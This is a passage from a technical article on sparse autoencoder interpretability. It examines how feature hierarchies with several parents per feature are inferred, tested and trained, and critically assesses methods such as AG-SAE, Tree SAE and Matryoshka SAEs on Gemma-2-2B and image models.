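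A whale's activation still contains the sea-creature direction, s, even though the sea-creature atom doesn't fire. If the whale direction, w, is as strong as the parent directions, m (mammal) and s, the activation is m + s + w, and its projection onto s is 1. The atom doesn't fire because its encoder has learned to respond to s − w, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on whales and 1 on tuna. Projecting the activation onto the atom's own direction, s, would recover the link between whales and sea creatures.

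But projections also pick up interference from other active features, which is the interference that sparse codes are meant to remove. Suppose 40 features of strength one are active, with random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Their combined projection onto an unrelated direction typically has a size of about 0.14. With 65,536 atoms and a threshold of 0.5, around 11 absent features would exceed the threshold on every token, and each could create false members and false crossings.

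## Reading a feature graph from activations

Most SAEs don't come with a hierarchy, so researchers who want one must infer it from which features are active together. These graphs usually contain many features with several parents, but some of the parent links come from the method rather than the network.

### From co-activation to links

If a child's presence implies its parent's, the parent should be active on nearly every input where the child is. The usual method checks this for every pair of features by computing

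coverage of c by p = (inputs where p and c are both active) / (inputs where c is active)

and draws a link from p to c if the coverage is above a threshold, such as 0.9. It then removes links that merely repeat a longer route.

Suppose a whale atom fires on 1,000 images. The animal atom is active on 980 of them, the mammal atom on 950 and the sea-creature atom on 920, so all three get a link to "whale". If "animal" also covers "mammal" and "sea creature", its direct link to "whale" is redundant, and removing it leaves "whale" with two parents, "mammal" and "sea creature". The links point downwards because few mammals or sea creatures are whales, so the whale atom covers only a small share of the images where the mammal or sea-creature atom fires.

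A threshold below 1 doesn't produce a partial order. If "animal" covers 90% of "mammal" and "mammal" covers 90% of "whale", "animal" might cover no whales, because the whales could all be among the mammals it misses. Two features that nearly always fire together also cover each other, which creates a loop.

Bussmann and colleagues used a different score to trace how features change as dictionaries grow. They trained separate SAEs with between 30 and 10,000 atoms and linked parent atoms in each SAE to child atoms in the next larger one. The score is the cosine similarity between the two atoms' strengths on tokens where the child is active, scaled by the ratio of their maximum strengths. They drew a link when the score was above 0.6.

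The result often formed a DAG instead of a tree. To simplify the display, they showed each atom only under its most similar parent, so the tree structure in their online viewer comes from that choice. They don't report how many atoms had several parents, and they warn against reading the trees as a full picture of the model's structure.

One advantage of linking across dictionaries is that a child can't stop a parent in a different SAE from firing. For example, the female-words atom in their 300-atom SAE still fires on "Lily", so its link to the Lily atom in the next SAE can survive.

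The threshold of 0.6 is less strict than it looks. If both atoms fire at the same constant strength and the parent is active on a fraction q of the child's tokens, their cosine similarity is √q, so a parent active on only 36% of the child's tokens would pass. Some of the second parents in these DAGs may be inactive on most of their children's tokens.

### More links than a forest allows

Grandien and colleagues applied a stricter version of the coverage method to SAEs trained on images. They used 500,000 images to build each graph for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They ignored features active on fewer than 20 images, set the coverage threshold at 0.9 and gave more weight to images where the child feature fired strongly. They then removed small isolated groups, features with very many children, and redundant links.

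Counting links is enough to show that a graph isn't a forest. In a forest, the number of links is the number of features minus the number of top-level features, which have no parent. If a graph has more links than that, at least one feature has more than one parent.

The graph for a TopK SAE has 2,120 features and 3,011 links. If no feature had more than one parent, the graph could have at most 1,959 links, because 161 of its features are top-level and have no parent. The table gives the same calculation for the other models, using averages over three training runs.

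| SAE | Features | Top-level features | Links | Links a forest would have | Extra links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 161 | 3,011 | 1,959 | 1,052 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 139 | 2,641 | 835 | 1,806 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 84 | 1,683 | 928 | 755 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 371 | 6,170 | 2,970 | 3,200 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 5,776 | 5,776 | 0 |

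EWG-SAE penalizes different groups of atoms by different amounts. The first Matryoshka model is the design by Bussmann and colleagues, and the second must reconstruct the input with several different numbers of active atoms. H-SAE has no extra links because its architecture is a forest. A sixth model, the Matching Pursuit SAE, produced an empty graph because its related atoms rarely fire together. It picks atoms one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over.

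The four models with post-hoc graphs also had extra links on two other image encoders. Each had between 163 and 1,395 on DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and between 585 and 3,616 on Gemma-4 E2B.

These totals don't show how many features have several parents. The 1,052 extra links in the TopK graph could belong to 1,052 features with two parents each (54% of all child features) or to far fewer features with many parents each. Absorption can also hide true parents, as in the earlier example of a hierarchy derived from SAE atoms.

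A graph with more parents per child isn't necessarily better. EWG-SAE averages 3.2 parents per child, the most of any model. But when Grandien and colleagues measured the correlation between how similar features were and how close they were in the graph, it was only 0.02 for EWG-SAE, against 0.19 for the TopK SAE and 0.25 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels.

Individual features provide clearer evidence of crossing. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B represent years. Most of the SAEs had features for the decade and features for the final digit, which fired once every ten years. The year 1987 belongs to both the 1980s and the years ending in 7, and neither group contains the other, so an atom for 1987 would have two parents.

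### Do the links behave like parents and children?

Coverage is only one property of a good hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements and a measure for each.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature stands for one concept | How similar the images it fires on are |
| Children are more specific than their parents | Share of links where the child's images are more similar to one another than the parent's are |
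| Siblings are related | How similar the siblings' strongest images are |
| A child implies its parent | Coverage |
| The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
| An active parent usually has an active child | How often at least one child is active |
| Parent and child strengths rise together | Correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's |

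The fifth requirement applies only on average. A picture of an egg, for example, may be clearer evidence for "egg" than for "chicken".

The TopK SAE did well on specificity and related siblings, so an ordinary SAE can learn features from which a sensible hierarchy could be built. It did poorly on the last three requirements.

The last one measures soft absorption. The average correlation was positive for every SAE, but each also had many parents with a negative one. Coverage counts a parent as active however weak its activation, so soft absorption can leave a link in place that hard absorption would delete. But Grandien and colleagues kept only the 64 strongest features on each image, so a parent that became too weak to be among them counted as absent.

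H-SAE always activates a parent with its child, yet it scored close to zero on specificity, where random links would score 0.5. The score is low because most of the children are incoherent, rather than because parents and children are reversed. For example, one parent fires on kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no clear connection to them. A feature that fires on a jumble of images counts as very general on this measure, so these children look broader than their parent. A model can therefore follow a tree perfectly without learning a meaningful one. The problem may be specific to image data or to this training setup, since Muchane and colleagues found many recognizable small atoms when they trained H-SAE on a language model.

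A link can also describe the network accurately without matching how the concepts are related in the world. In one of the Matryoshka SAEs, a feature for "pool" is the parent of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to CLIP's captions, which use the same word for very different things. If the graph also put billiards under a feature for games, billiards would have two parents, one of them only because the word "pool" is ambiguous.

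### Where false parents come from

A feature that is active very often can pass the coverage test as the parent of many unrelated features. Cao and colleagues describe a feature in a Tree SAE that fires on 20% of tokens and has no recognizable meaning. Its direction closely matches the direction in which the activations vary most. Most of the narrower features they could interpret were active only when this one was, so coverage alone would make it their parent.

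A rare feature can also appear to be the child of a common one by chance. If a feature is active on half of all inputs, the probability that it covers at least 18 of a child's 20 inputs by chance is about 1 in 5,000. In a dictionary of 6,144 atoms, the common feature would have about one false child if all the other features were that rare.

Grandien and colleagues removed any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, or about 307 features. But they did this before removing redundant links, so the count included grandchildren, and a genuine feature for "animal" could easily exceed the limit.

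Faint activations can also produce false parents. For example, Tree SAE's time feature fires faintly on the names of political parties. Cao and colleagues also found a mismatched pair with coverage above 0.98 in a Matryoshka SAE, which has no switch forcing a parent to fire with its child. Ignoring weak activations would remove such links, but also true parents weakened by soft absorption. In the earlier example, the tree penalty reduced the sea-creature atom to 0.34 on whales. Activation strength alone can't show whether a faint parent is false or partly absorbed.

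A missing link can turn an ancestor into a parent. Suppose "animal" covers 97% of whales but only 88% of mammals, because some narrower atoms have absorbed it. The link from "animal" to "mammal" then fails the 0.9 test, so the link from "animal" to "whale" no longer looks redundant. "Whale" ends up with both "mammal" and "animal" as parents, even though "animal" contains "mammal".

Redundant copies have a similar effect. Suppose two atoms for "mammal" each fire on 1,000 images and share 880 of them, including all the whales. Neither covers 90% of the other, so they aren't linked, but both become parents of "whale". This may account for many of the extra links in the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity levels. About 1,700 of its features each had a sibling with which they shared more than half of the images that either fired on.

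False links seem to be common, and not only among second parents. Shen and colleagues had a language model judge relations from a Matryoshka SAE without telling it which method had produced them. It accepted 35% of the relations where the child feature had several parents and 30% of those where it had one.

### Comparing directions as well as activity

Cao and colleagues propose a second test, the reconstruction condition, to catch pairs that fire together but have unrelated meanings. They train a linear probe to detect when the child is active and take the probe's direction, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a parent p and a child c is

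S(p, c) = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are the directions of the two atoms and all vectors have length one. The score is high only if both atoms point towards the child's concept. Comparing the two atoms directly wouldn't work, because a parent and a child that share no content can be perpendicular. In pairs with perfect coverage, the average cosine similarity was only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE, ignoring signs.

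The test rejected the feature that fires on 20% of tokens as a parent for each of the ten children examined. It also rejected the time feature as a parent of the party-name feature, but accepted it as a parent of two features with related meanings.

The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. One of the time feature's children fires on "Monday". A feature for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe for "Monday" better than the time feature did, although Monday has nothing to do with numbers. Cao and colleagues therefore require both coverage, which ensures that the parent is broad enough, and reconstruction, which ensures that the meanings are related.

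This test works for two parents in principle, because the whole whale vector, m + s + w, has the same cosine similarity (0.58) with both. This is true even if the sea-creature atom does not fire on whales, so the test can find a parent that coverage misses.

But a probe learns the direction that best separates whales from the other inputs, which may not be the whole whale vector. If the other inputs are land mammals, fish and unrelated images, the direction with the widest margin has a similarity of only 0.41 with each parent. If they also include dugongs, which produce m + s, the best direction is w alone, and its similarity with both parents is zero. Adding other concepts with the same parents to the data could therefore make the test reject the child's true parents.

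### Separating direct from indirect links

Bhalla and colleagues use a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed to study magnets, to find features that interact directly. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The term hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j are related once the states of all the other features are known.

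This should help with the ancestor problem. "Whale" and "animal" often fire together because of their shared link to "mammal". If the mammal atom is active, the animal atom must be too, whether or not there is a whale, and if the mammal atom is inactive, the whale atom must be as well. So "whale" and "animal" are independent given the state of "mammal", and the model needs no coupling between them. Features that fire all the time should also have weak couplings, because h accounts for their activity.

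The model's couplings are symmetric, so they don't show which feature is the parent, although coverage could. An absorbed parent can also look like a rival. If the sea-creature atom never fires on whales, its coupling with the whale atom will be negative, as it would be for two mutually exclusive categories. Fitting the model to a dictionary of 6,144 atoms also means estimating almost 19 million couplings.

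Bhalla and colleagues designed the method to find groups of features that together represent a continuous quantity, such as temperature, not hierarchies. When they compared five measures on groups for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings and conditional co-activation, which is close to coverage, separated the groups most clearly, while similarity between atom directions did not. The Ising model's advantage for finding parents is therefore still theoretical.

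### Different parents, same reconstruction

Even a perfect test of co-activation would describe only one dictionary, and another dictionary could fit the same data equally well with a different graph. Shen and colleagues give an identity that shows this exactly. Split the child's direction into a part along each parent and a remainder r:

d_c = δ₁d₁ + … + δₖdₖ + r

If the child fires at strength f_c and its parents at f₁ to fₖ, then

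f_c d_c + f₁d₁ + … + fₖdₖ = f_c r + (f₁ + δ₁f_c)d₁ + … + (fₖ + δₖf_c)dₖ

The right-hand side removes the parents' content from the child and increases the parents' strengths to compensate. The total is the same on every input, whatever the values of δ.

The next table applies this to a whale, m + s + w. The last row adds an unrelated fish direction f, perpendicular to the others.

| Direction of the whale atom | Active atoms besides whale | Parents of "whale" | L1 cost with atoms of length one |
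|---|---|---|---|
| s + w | Mammal at 1 | Mammal | 2.41 |
| w | Mammal and sea creature at 1 | Mammal, sea creature | 3.00 |
| w − 0.1f | Mammal and sea creature at 1, fish at 0.1 | Mammal, sea creature, fish | 3.10 |

All three dictionaries reconstruct the whale exactly, so the choice between them depends on the prior rather than on reconstruction error. In the third, the fish atom is active on every whale, so it gets a perfect score on the coverage test. The L1 penalty here is lowest for the dictionary with the fewest parents, so minimizing it removes both the false parent and the true one.

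The identity applies to codes, and an encoder may not be able to compute every code. The adjusted strength of a parent is the sum of two ReLU outputs, which a single ReLU can't always reproduce, although it can in the whale example. The ambiguity still appears in practice. When Shen and colleagues used this reallocation to update a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B, its absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, while the share of variance explained changed by only 0.00004.

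Only a limited amount of content can move in the opposite direction, from parent to child, because strengths can't be negative. Suppose the whale atom starts as w and absorbs a share t of the sea direction. On a whale with strengths f_sea and f_whale, the sea-creature atom must then fire at f_sea − t · f_whale. The largest possible t is therefore the smallest ratio of f_sea to f_whale across the whales in the data. A single whale with no sea content, perhaps one in a museum, would reduce this limit to zero.

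That applies only if the reconstruction has to be exact. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, the fully sea-absorbed dictionary has a lower total loss than the unabsorbed one unless more than about 11% of whales appear without sea content. Below that share, its lower penalty on ordinary whales outweighs its errors on the exceptions, so training can produce the wrong dictionary even when the data contain examples that identify the right one.

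### If whales are the only marine mammals

Suppose the data contain whales but no other marine mammals, such as dugongs or seals. An atom that fires on every whale then fires exactly when the mammal and sea-creature atoms are both active. It could mean "whale" or "mammal and sea creature". Coverage is perfect in both cases, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two meanings.

The atom's direction doesn't settle the question either. The direction w appears exactly when m and s appear together, so it could represent something specific to whales or something the network adds whenever a mammal lives in the sea.

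Shen and colleagues found a real feature that comes close to this. Feature 7707 in their graph for Gemma-2-2B fires on references to appellants, the people who bring appeals. Its three parents respond to appellate language, forms of the word "appeal", and the parties in a lawsuit. In 4.9 million tokens, all three parents were active together 448 times, and feature 7707 was active on 442 of those. It might represent appellants specifically, or just the combination of its parents. The six exceptions could help decide which, unless the feature's activation only fell slightly below the threshold in those cases.

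Two kinds of input would separate the meanings in the whale example.

| Input | If the atom means "whale" | If the atom means "mammal and sea creature" |
|---|---|---|
| A dugong in the sea | Silent | Active |
| A whale in a museum | Active | Silent |

A random sample may contain very few dugongs or museum whales. If all 448 marine mammals in a sample are whales, the true share of other marine mammals could still be as high as about 0.7%, at 95% confidence. Collecting examples of both deliberately is more efficient.

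The network must also have had a chance to learn the difference between "whale" and "marine mammal". If whales were the only marine mammals in its own training data, it may never have formed separate concepts for the two. Its response to a dugong would then show how it handles an unfamiliar animal, not which of the two concepts it had learned.

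## Learning which features have several parents

Reconstruction can't determine which parents a feature has, and testing parents one at a time produces many false positives. The Adaptive Graph Sparse Autoencoder (AG-SAE), which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, evaluates each feature's parents as a complete set, then uses the resulting graph to retrain the features.

### Choosing a whole set of parents

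AG-SAE starts from several SAEs trained separately on the same activations. For Gemma-2-2B there are four, with between 2,048 and 16,384 atoms, and a feature's parents can come from any of them. For each feature, the method narrows the possible parents down to 12 and tries every set of up to three, which makes 298 sets. A set has to pass four tests:

- Coverage: all its members are active together on at least 40% of the inputs where the child is active.
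- Match: the members' contributions add up to something close to the child's contribution.
- Novelty: adding the child to its parents lowers the reconstruction error by at least 0.03% of the error that using no atoms would leave.
- Comparison: its match is at least 0.001 better than that of every smaller set inside it, including the empty set, and every other set of the same size.

The match between a child c and a set of parents P is

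match(c, P) = 1 − average of ‖f_c d_c − Σ f_p d_p‖² / average of ‖f_c d_c‖²

where the sum runs over the parents and the averages run over inputs where the child is active. The match must also exceed nearly all the scores that random and deliberately wrong parents get.

In the whale example, suppose a large dictionary has a single atom for the whole whale, m + s + w, and a smaller dictionary has separate atoms for "mammal" (m) and "sea creature" (s). The smaller dictionary also has a fish atom that fires weakly on whales, at 0.1.

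| Candidate parents of "whale" | Match |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Mammal | 0.33 |
| Mammal and sea creature | 0.67 |
| Mammal, sea creature and fish | 0.66 |
| Two copies of mammal | 0 |

The two true parents give the best match. A graph based on coverage alone would accept the fish atom and both copies of "mammal". Here, adding the fish atom makes the match slightly worse, and adding a second copy of "mammal" counts the same content twice.

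The method takes the passing set with the highest match, adds all its links at once, then moves on to the next. It skips any set that would create a loop.

### Second parents the tests can miss

When parents overlap, adding up their contributions counts the shared part twice. Suppose again that "mammal" and "sea creature" share an animal part a, so that "mammal" is a + m₁, "sea creature" is a + s₁ and the whale is a + m₁ + s₁ + w, with all parts perpendicular and equally strong. "Mammal" alone leaves out s₁ and w, for a match of 0.5. Adding "sea creature" supplies s₁ but counts a twice, so the match stays at 0.5 and the pair fails the comparison. In general, "sea creature" is accepted as a second parent only if s₁ is stronger than a.

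The novelty test has a similar problem with a concept that is exactly the intersection of its parents, such as "educational software". The concept adds nothing to its two parents, so the pair fails the test. A set containing only the stronger parent can still pass, which leaves the concept with one parent, as in a tree. In practice, the threshold is low enough that imperfect atoms will often pass.

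Missing links within one dictionary are a bigger gap. If the mammal, sea-creature and whale atoms are all in the same SAE and none has absorbed another, the whale atom points along w, perpendicular to both parents. The match is then −2, below the empty set's 0, so the method gives the whale atom no parents, even though this is the code that a graph penalty is meant to protect. In AG-SAE's final graph for Gemma-2-2B, only 0.33% of the links, about 30 of 9,192, join atoms in the same dictionary. The rest connect features in different descriptions of the activation.

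The coverage threshold is also far looser than the 90% that Grandien and colleagues used. It is much weaker than strong heredity, since a set can pass even if one or more of its members are missing on 60% of the child's inputs.

### Feeding the graph back into the features

Once it has a graph, AG-SAE trains the dictionaries again with an extra loss. This loss favours parents that help predict what their child contributes, and favours the chosen set of parents over other candidate sets. It also pushes parents to be active whenever the child is, and stops the child's own part from shrinking to nothing. Shen and colleagues weight the extra loss to supply about 3% of the training gradient.

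As with a graph penalty, this can also make a false parent look better supported the next time the method checks it.

The next step, absorption realignment, is supposed to return absorbed content to the parents. Shen and colleagues justify it with the identity from the previous section, which moves content from a child to its parents without changing their total. But a child and its parents usually belong to different dictionaries, and each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation alone. Moving content from one dictionary to another would leave the first reconstruction with too little and the second with too much.

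In the milder version described in the appendix, the child keeps its full direction. The method writes this direction as a remainder plus a share of each parent's direction, and training on the child then also adjusts the parents' directions. Keeping the full direction matters because a child with all its parents' content removed would fail the match test in the next round and lose its links.

Realignment reduces absorption, though by how much depends on the measure. In a separate test on a trained SAE with 15,306 known cases of absorption, one round of realignment updated 82% of the cases and resolved 71%, but the overall absorption score fell by only a third. Either new cases appeared, or the score includes cases beyond the known ones.

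The method also fills gaps in the dictionary. If the reconstruction error on a child and its parents keeps pointing in the same direction, the method assigns that direction to an existing atom or creates a new atom for it. Then it discards the graph, induces a new one from the revised dictionaries and repeats the cycle. It stops when at most 5% of the features have changed parents and the features' contributions have changed by at most 10%. On Gemma-2-2B, the last of five cycles changed 3.06% of the parent sets. A stable graph is consistent with its dictionary but can still contain wrong links.

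### A toy model with known parents

No correct graph is known for real activations, so Shen and colleagues also ran AG-SAE on the synthetic data in which HSAE and Tree SAE had missed all eight pairs of parents. AG-SAE recovered all 24 features and all 24 parent sets.

The researchers also listed 32 tempting mistakes, such as treating a grandparent as a parent or giving only one parent of a pair. AG-SAE avoided all of them, Tree SAE avoided 28 and HSAE avoided 25. These scores mean little by themselves, because a method that found no links would also avoid all 32.

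This is a clean result on data that suit the method well. Every child obeys strong heredity, and the features' directions overlap with those of their relatives, as the match test requires. When the parents are perpendicular and the strengths are equal, a second parent improves the match only if its cosine similarity with the child is above 0.5. The data contain no noise, and there are as many dimensions as features, so the network can represent every feature without superposition.

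The toy test also gives little evidence about training with a graph, because a plain SAE already recovered all 24 features and AG-SAE trained as an ordinary SAE for the first 38,000 of its 40,000 steps. The test measures whether the method can infer the right graph from a nearly perfect dictionary.

A much simpler method might have done that too. The misleading correlated pairs were active together on about 70% of the child's inputs, so a 90% coverage threshold would reject them, and pruning redundant links would remove the links to grandparents. Shen and colleagues compared AG-SAE with this kind of after-the-fact graph on real activations, but not on the toy data, where the graph's links could have been checked against the true ones.

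A standard benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), wouldn't fill this gap because none of its features has two parents. It generates activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, which is far closer to a real model than the toy data, but its hierarchy is a "forest of trees". Each of the 128 top-level features has four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, which puts 10,880 features in trees and leaves 5,504 outside the hierarchy. Siblings also exclude each other, so two children of "animal" could never overlap as mammals and sea creatures do.

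The benchmark measures how well an SAE reconstructs the data, finds the features and detects when they fire. It doesn't score links, and none of its features has a second parent, so a method can't score higher for finding one. An SAE with a single-parent prior already matches the structure of this data.

Adding a second parent would be easy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso enforce the hierarchy by multiplying a child's strength by an indicator for its parent, so a second parent would only need a second indicator. Their software accepts custom rules of this kind, and Shen and colleagues followed the same procedure to build their 24 features. Like *SynthSAEBench*, the generator in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) requires an active child to have an active parent.

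### The graph for Gemma-2-2B

On activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, most features ended up with no links at all.

| Place in the graph | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No parents or children | 19,912 | 64.82% |
| Children but no parents | 3,715 | 12.09% |
| One parent | 5,421 | 17.65% |
| Two or three parents | 1,670 | 5.44% |

Of the features that have a parent, 23.55% have more than one. This share depends heavily on the dictionary. It is 48% for features in the smallest dictionary and 19% for those in the largest, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Most links run from a smaller dictionary to a larger one, as one would expect if broad features come first, but 28% run the other way.

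Shen and colleagues then checked a sample of relations, each made up of a child and its whole set of parents, on activations that the method hadn't used. The prediction check tests whether the set of parents predicts the child's contribution better than smaller or rival sets do. The redundancy check tests whether the child adds anything beyond its parents. In the meaning check, a language model judges whether the relation makes sense.

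The main baseline linked the atoms of four ordinary SAEs after training, using the similarity score of Bussmann and colleagues and keeping up to three parents per child. The table gives the percentage of relations that passed.

| Method | Prediction, one parent | Prediction, several | Meaning, one parent | Meaning, several | All three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.75 | 97.00 | 76.88 | 75.00 | 69.56 |
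| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 71.50 | 32.63 | 69.13 | 58.25 | 40.63 |
| Matryoshka SAE, linked afterwards | 60.38 | 35.38 | 30.38 | 35.00 | 25.44 |
| HSAE | 92.88 | n/a | 56.88 | n/a | 51.13 |
| Tree SAE | 24.63 | n/a | 23.25 | n/a | 18.75 |

The methods aren't quite comparable in the last column, because HSAE and Tree SAE have only single parents to check. The published figures imply a pass rate of 74% for AG-SAE's single-parent relations, against 51% for HSAE's. About 65% of AG-SAE's relations with several parents passed. If that rate holds for the whole graph, roughly 1,090 of the 1,670 features with several parents would pass all three checks.

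### How far the checks are independent

The prediction and redundancy checks closely resemble the tests that AG-SAE uses to choose parents. AG-SAE accepts a set of parents only if the set beats its subsets and rivals, and the prediction check tests much the same thing on new data. Passing shows that the choices weren't due to chance in the original sample. But the baselines didn't select parents for this property, so the gap between 97% and 33% exaggerates how much better AG-SAE's parents are.

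The prediction check also favours links between separate dictionaries. At the average cosine similarity of 0.044 that Cao and colleagues measured in a Tree SAE, a parent can predict at most about 0.2% of its child's contribution, and the check requires 0.1%. Many correct links would therefore pass only narrowly or fail. The single-parent results fit this explanation, as the three methods that link separate dictionaries scored between 71.50% and 99.75%, compared with 24.63% to 60.38% for the methods with one shared dictionary.

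The meaning check is better evidence because it was not used to choose the links. AG-SAE still scores highest on it, but by a smaller margin, with 75% against 58% for relations with several parents and 77% against 69% for relations with one.

This evidence depends on one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which both wrote the descriptions of the features and judged the relations between them. Its instructions were also more lenient for several parents. With one parent, it had to decide whether the child's concept was a subset or a more specific version of the parent's. With several, it saw only the descriptions and had to decide whether each parent was relevant to the child's meaning and whether together they covered it. For example, "steering wheel" could pass as a child of "car" and "wheel", although a steering wheel isn't a car.

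Sets of three parents passed the meaning check more often than pairs did (79% against 71%), even though each extra parent is another chance to fail. A third parent may simply cover more of the child's description. Shen and colleagues report no human judgements to compare with the model's, so it's hard to say how many accepted parents are parents in the strict sense, where the parent is present whenever the child is.

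### The appellant feature

Feature 7707, the appellant feature from the previous section, is the clearest example of a feature with several parents. Shen and colleagues chose it because its vocabulary is easy to interpret, so it may not be typical.

The parents are much broader than the child. Feature 7707 was active on 484 tokens, while its parents were active on about 4,000 (appellate language), 1,200 ("appeal") and 10,000 (parties in a lawsuit). The "appeal" feature also fires on non-legal uses of the word, so it isn't a narrower version of the feature for appellate language.

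All three parents help to predict the child's contribution. In the next table, 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Parents used | Fit to feature 7707 |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.550 |
| Best rival set of three | 0.463 |
| "Appeal" and parties | 0.454 |
| Appellate language and parties | 0.441 |
| Appellate language and "appeal" | 0.346 |
| "Appeal" only, the best single parent | 0.245 |

A tree would allow only one of these parents, and even the best one gives less than half the fit of all three. But the runner-up set, which replaces the feature for appellate language with a different feature, still fits slightly better than any pair. So there is good evidence that feature 7707 has more than one parent, but weaker evidence for this particular set of three.

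Where the child and all its parents are active, adding the child lowers the reconstruction error by 6.2% of the error with no atoms, about 200 times the required minimum. The child is therefore more than a copy of its parents, but this doesn't show whether it means more than their combination.

### Do the second parents make the difference?

To test whether choosing parents as a set helps, Shen and colleagues kept the dictionary and the candidates fixed and changed only the selection method. The share of relations with several parents that passed the prediction check rose from 34.80% when they chose each parent separately to 66.13% when they chose whole sets. The share that also passed the redundancy check rose from 31.68% to 64.25%. Retraining the dictionary once and inducing the graph again raised the two figures to 73.30% and 69.63%.

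The dictionary stayed the same, so better features can't explain the first improvement. Part of that improvement follows from how the check is defined, since it tests whole sets of parents against competing sets. The comparison still supports judging parents together, because a parent that looks good alone may add nothing once another parent is in the set.

AG-SAE's stronger steering effects are harder to connect to second parents. It did better than the plain SAE at both adding and removing for 21 of the 26 first letters, but the advantage was mostly limited to the best atom for each letter. Per active atom, AG-SAE's removal effect was 21% larger with the best atom alone, 5% larger with the best two and less than 3% larger with more. The plain SAE seems to hold about as much information on each letter but spread it over more atoms, as absorption would cause it to do.

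Longer training doesn't explain the gain. From the same starting point, Shen and colleagues trained one copy with the full AG-SAE method and two copies as ordinary SAEs, each for 40,000 steps. They tracked the weaker of the two steering effects for each of 13 features. On average, this effect rose by 0.87 logits with AG-SAE and fell by 0.22 and 0.16 with the two ordinary SAEs.

However, these first-letter tests don't involve crossing categories. A more direct test would compare the full AG-SAE with a version that allows each feature at most one parent. Without that comparison, the better steering could come from the retraining, the realignment or the single-parent links. Concepts that cut across other groups, such as "sea creature", would also be more informative to test than letters.

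Tree SAE's absorption score raises a similar doubt, because it had the lowest rate in the comparison, 5.11% against 9.16% for AG-SAE, with only one parent per feature. Shen and colleagues say that Tree SAE had an advantage because it used fewer atoms per input, about 41 against 50. But in the 2024 study of absorption in language models, sparser SAEs had more absorption, so using fewer atoms might have been a handicap. Tree SAE's strict switch might also explain its low absorption. Despite that low rate, Tree SAE's links did far worse than AG-SAE's on every check.

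### Other models and other graphs

Shen and colleagues' main results use MiniPile, a general collection of text. They repeated the analysis on biomedical text from PubMed and on a different model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, with two larger dictionaries.

| Model and text | Features with parents that have several | One parent: pass all three checks | Several parents: pass all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
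| Gemma-2-2B, MiniPile | 23.55% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, PubMed | 24.82% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-2B-Base, MiniPile | 32.81% | 63% | 62% |

Features with several parents are therefore not specific to one model or one kind of text. The PubMed result also suggests that they don't depend on data that mixes many subjects. But the method, its thresholds and the judge were nearly the same each time, so any bias in them would affect every result.

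As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated these results, and no other published SAE appears to learn several parents for a feature. Some methods have similar names but do something else. For example, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, build an SAE with a graph that links neurons that fire together. The graph makes the atoms' directions vary smoothly across those neurons, but it doesn't assign parents to features.
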